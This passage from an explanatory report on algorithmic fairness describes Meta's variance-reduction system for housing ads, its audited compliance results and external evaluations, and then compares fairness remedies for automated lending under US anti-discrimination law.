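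Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe Meta's design, which works in a loop:

1. The system collects an ad's showings in batches.
2. It counts each batch by sex and by race, which it estimates with BISG, and adds random noise to the counts to protect users' privacy.
3. It adds the batch to the ad's running totals and updates the variance.
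4. When the ad next competes for a place on someone's screen, a program called the controller reads which groups the ad has underserved, along with a numerical summary of that user's activity on Meta.
5. The controller raises or lowers the ad's bid in the auction, or leaves it alone, which changes the chance that this user sees the ad.

The summary of a user's activity leaves out race and sex. The controller learns from practice auctions, in which it earns a point for each showing to an underserved group and loses one for each showing to an overserved group. It receives only the total for each batch, with noise added, and infers from these totals which kinds of users tend to earn points. Separate controllers handle sex and race. If their outputs differ, the system makes no adjustment.

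In a two-week trial, the version that could raise and lower bids reduced the share of ads with a variance above 10 percent by 76 percent for sex and 54 percent for estimated race. A version that could only raise bids reduced that share by 54 percent for sex and 30 percent for estimated race. The improvement usually took about two weeks to level off.

### Targets and compliance

The settlement doesn't require every ad to stay within the limit. It sets the share of housing ads that must do so over each four-month reporting period. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by the consulting firm that checks Meta's compliance, gives these results for May to August 2024:

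| Variance | Target, ads with 300 or more showings | Result | Target, ads with more than 1,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10 percent | 90.2 | 93.7 | 91.7 | 95.1 |
| Sex, at most 5 percent | 78.3 | 86.3 | 84.5 | 89.0 |
| Estimated race, at most 10 percent | 80.1 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 85.5 |
| Estimated race, at most 5 percent | 56.8 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 68.8 |

Meta met every target. Its results had improved since the first report in 2023, when 77.2 percent of the larger ads were within 10 percent for estimated race.

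The review was less independent than the table suggests. Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and pays for its work, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied, and its figures matched Meta's exactly, which confirms the arithmetic but not the totals. It had no data on individual users, so it tested Meta's method on invented data and found that the results depended on the cutoff for assigning race. Meta counts a user as belonging to a group when BISG gives a probability of at least 50 percent. Guidehouse accepted this cutoff as common practice, despite the errors that such thresholds can cause.

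### What outside researchers found

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, argue that Meta could meet the targets without giving more people a chance to see an ad. The formula counts showings instead of people. An ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. The targets also count small and large ads equally. Using public data on about 33,000 political ads, they calculated that if Meta left out the largest 19 percent of ads, as the race target allows, 79 percent of showings would not be subject to the limit. They did not find that Meta does this.

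They also ran the same ads with and without the system. Housing ads must use the system, so they took ads for other things, such as hair products, golf and universities, and labeled one copy of each as a housing ad. Each copy ran for a day on a budget of $20. They inferred recipients' race from location, using audiences they had built from North Carolina voter records.

In all 18 comparisons, the racial variance was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it. With the system, it was below 5 percent in 15 of the 18. The researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they instead used the average audience of the ads that ran with the system. This somewhat favors those ads, but it can't easily explain such a consistent difference.

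Across 36 pairs of ads, the system's corrections reduced the number of people reached by an average of 9.8 percent and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12 percent. The hair-product ad normally went mostly to Black women. In four of its six comparisons, the system made the audience more balanced but reduced the number of people reached in both groups.

The system's job and credit versions seemed much weaker. When the researchers labeled the hair-product ad as a housing ad, 43 to 44 percent of its showings went to Black users. When they labeled it as a job or credit ad, the share was 55 to 60 percent, close to the 60 to 65 percent without the system. This test used a single ad and three audiences, so it is weak evidence about other job and credit ads. But the settlement sets no targets for those ads, because Meta extended the system to them voluntarily.

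As an alternative to Meta's system, Imana and colleagues split each $20 budget equally among white men, white women, Black men and Black women. In most comparisons, this reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person, so Meta's design made fairness more expensive than it had to be. But splitting the budget this way means spending money explicitly by race and sex, which is harder to defend legally.

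### The end of the settlement in 2026

When the Justice Department announced the targets in January 2023, it said court oversight would last through June 27, 2026. Its page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse, the latest from October 2024 and updated that December. Unless the court or the parties extended the agreement, Meta has not had to run the system or submit to review since June 27. Meta can change the job and credit versions at any time.

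The dispute over Meta's ads has also moved to areas the settlement did not cover. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* discusses a later private lawsuit about education ads.

### Live control, aggregate measurement

Meta's system intervenes in individual auctions, but it measures fairness only in totals after each batch, not for each decision to show someone an ad. In effect, it is a rapid aggregate audit whose results feed directly into the next decisions.

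The method suits advertising because a popular ad can be shown thousands of times in a day. Imana and colleagues saw the system begin to act within a few hours. A lender that makes 100 decisions a day would wait much longer for a useful batch. Advertising mistakes are also easier to make up for, since someone who misses an ad today may see it tomorrow. If a lender wrongly denies one woman and then approves another to balance the figures, the first woman still has no loan.

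### Is the correction itself discrimination?

Because of the shield, the lender would have denied a loan to the man third in line but given one to a woman with an identical file. Under US credit law, that is almost certainly disparate treatment, even though the shield is meant to make the totals fairer.

Meta's system is harder to classify because the controller never receives a user's race or sex. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system works, it has the same effect as using those characteristics directly. The controller's training supports this view, since it earns points only by recognizing activity patterns typical of underserved groups. A lender that trained a similar controller to approve loans would have difficulty denying that it was intentionally using a proxy for race or sex, which Regulation B forbids.

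In Meta's favor, the Justice Department accepted its system as a remedy, and a court approved the agreement. But approving a settlement does not establish that the method is lawful in general. Changing who sees an ad also affects any one person much less than changing who gets a loan.

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employment case, the Supreme Court considered New Haven's decision to throw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because few minority candidates had scored high enough. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But it said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. A shield resembles New Haven's decision because it changes results after it is clear who would succeed, while choosing a fairer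 model before anyone applies is closer to designing the exam.

### Looking for a less discriminatory model

Lenders can often train many models that predict defaults about equally well but approve different people. Suppose one model approves 80 percent of men and 70 percent of women, and 5 percent of its borrowers default. Another, which uses slightly different inputs, approves 79 percent of men and 75 percent of women, and 5.1 percent of its borrowers default. The lender can choose the second model. The lender needs information about sex to compare the models, but neither model uses sex to decide on a loan, and two people with the same file get the same decision.

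The best-known outside test of this approach involved Upstart, an online lender that had been criticized for using applicants' education in its model. In 2020, Upstart and two advocacy groups agreed to have Relman Colfax, a civil-rights law firm, independently monitor Upstart's lending. The firm found that the model approved Black applicants at a substantially lower rate than white applicants, and it identified an alternative model with a smaller gap. Upstart and the firm then disagreed about how much accuracy an alternative could lose and still be a realistic replacement. They had not resolved this disagreement when the monitorship ended in 2024.

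Finding a fairer model may be easier than agreeing that a lender should use it. In the example above, a lender with $1 billion in loans would see an extra $1 million go into default if it chose the second model. Someone has to decide whether 5 more approvals for every 100 women are worth that loss. The new Illinois law gives lenders a reason to consider this tradeoff, but federal credit rules no longer do. A lender that picks a model because of its effect on racial totals might also face the objection that its choice was race-conscious.

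The search also happens before the model makes real decisions. If the lender replaces its agent every month, it has to repeat the search each time, and a gap can still open later when different people start to apply.

### A second look for everyone

A lender can respond to an alarm without using group membership to change anyone's result. It could send every marginal denial, whatever the applicant's sex or race, to a loan officer until it finds the cause. If most of the qualified applicants the agent has been denying are women, the review will mostly help women.

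Suppose 85 percent of both men and women qualify for a loan. The agent approves only qualified applicants, but it approves just 80 percent of all men and 70 percent of all women. If loan officers correct two-thirds of the wrongful denials in each group, the approval rates rise to about 83 and 80 percent. The gap shrinks from 10 points to about 3, and no qualified man loses a loan.

Unlike a shield, this method can't guarantee that the gap stays within a limit. Loan officers may share the agent's bias against seasonal work and confirm its denials. They also can't remove a gap caused by a neutral rule such as the $400,000 minimum.
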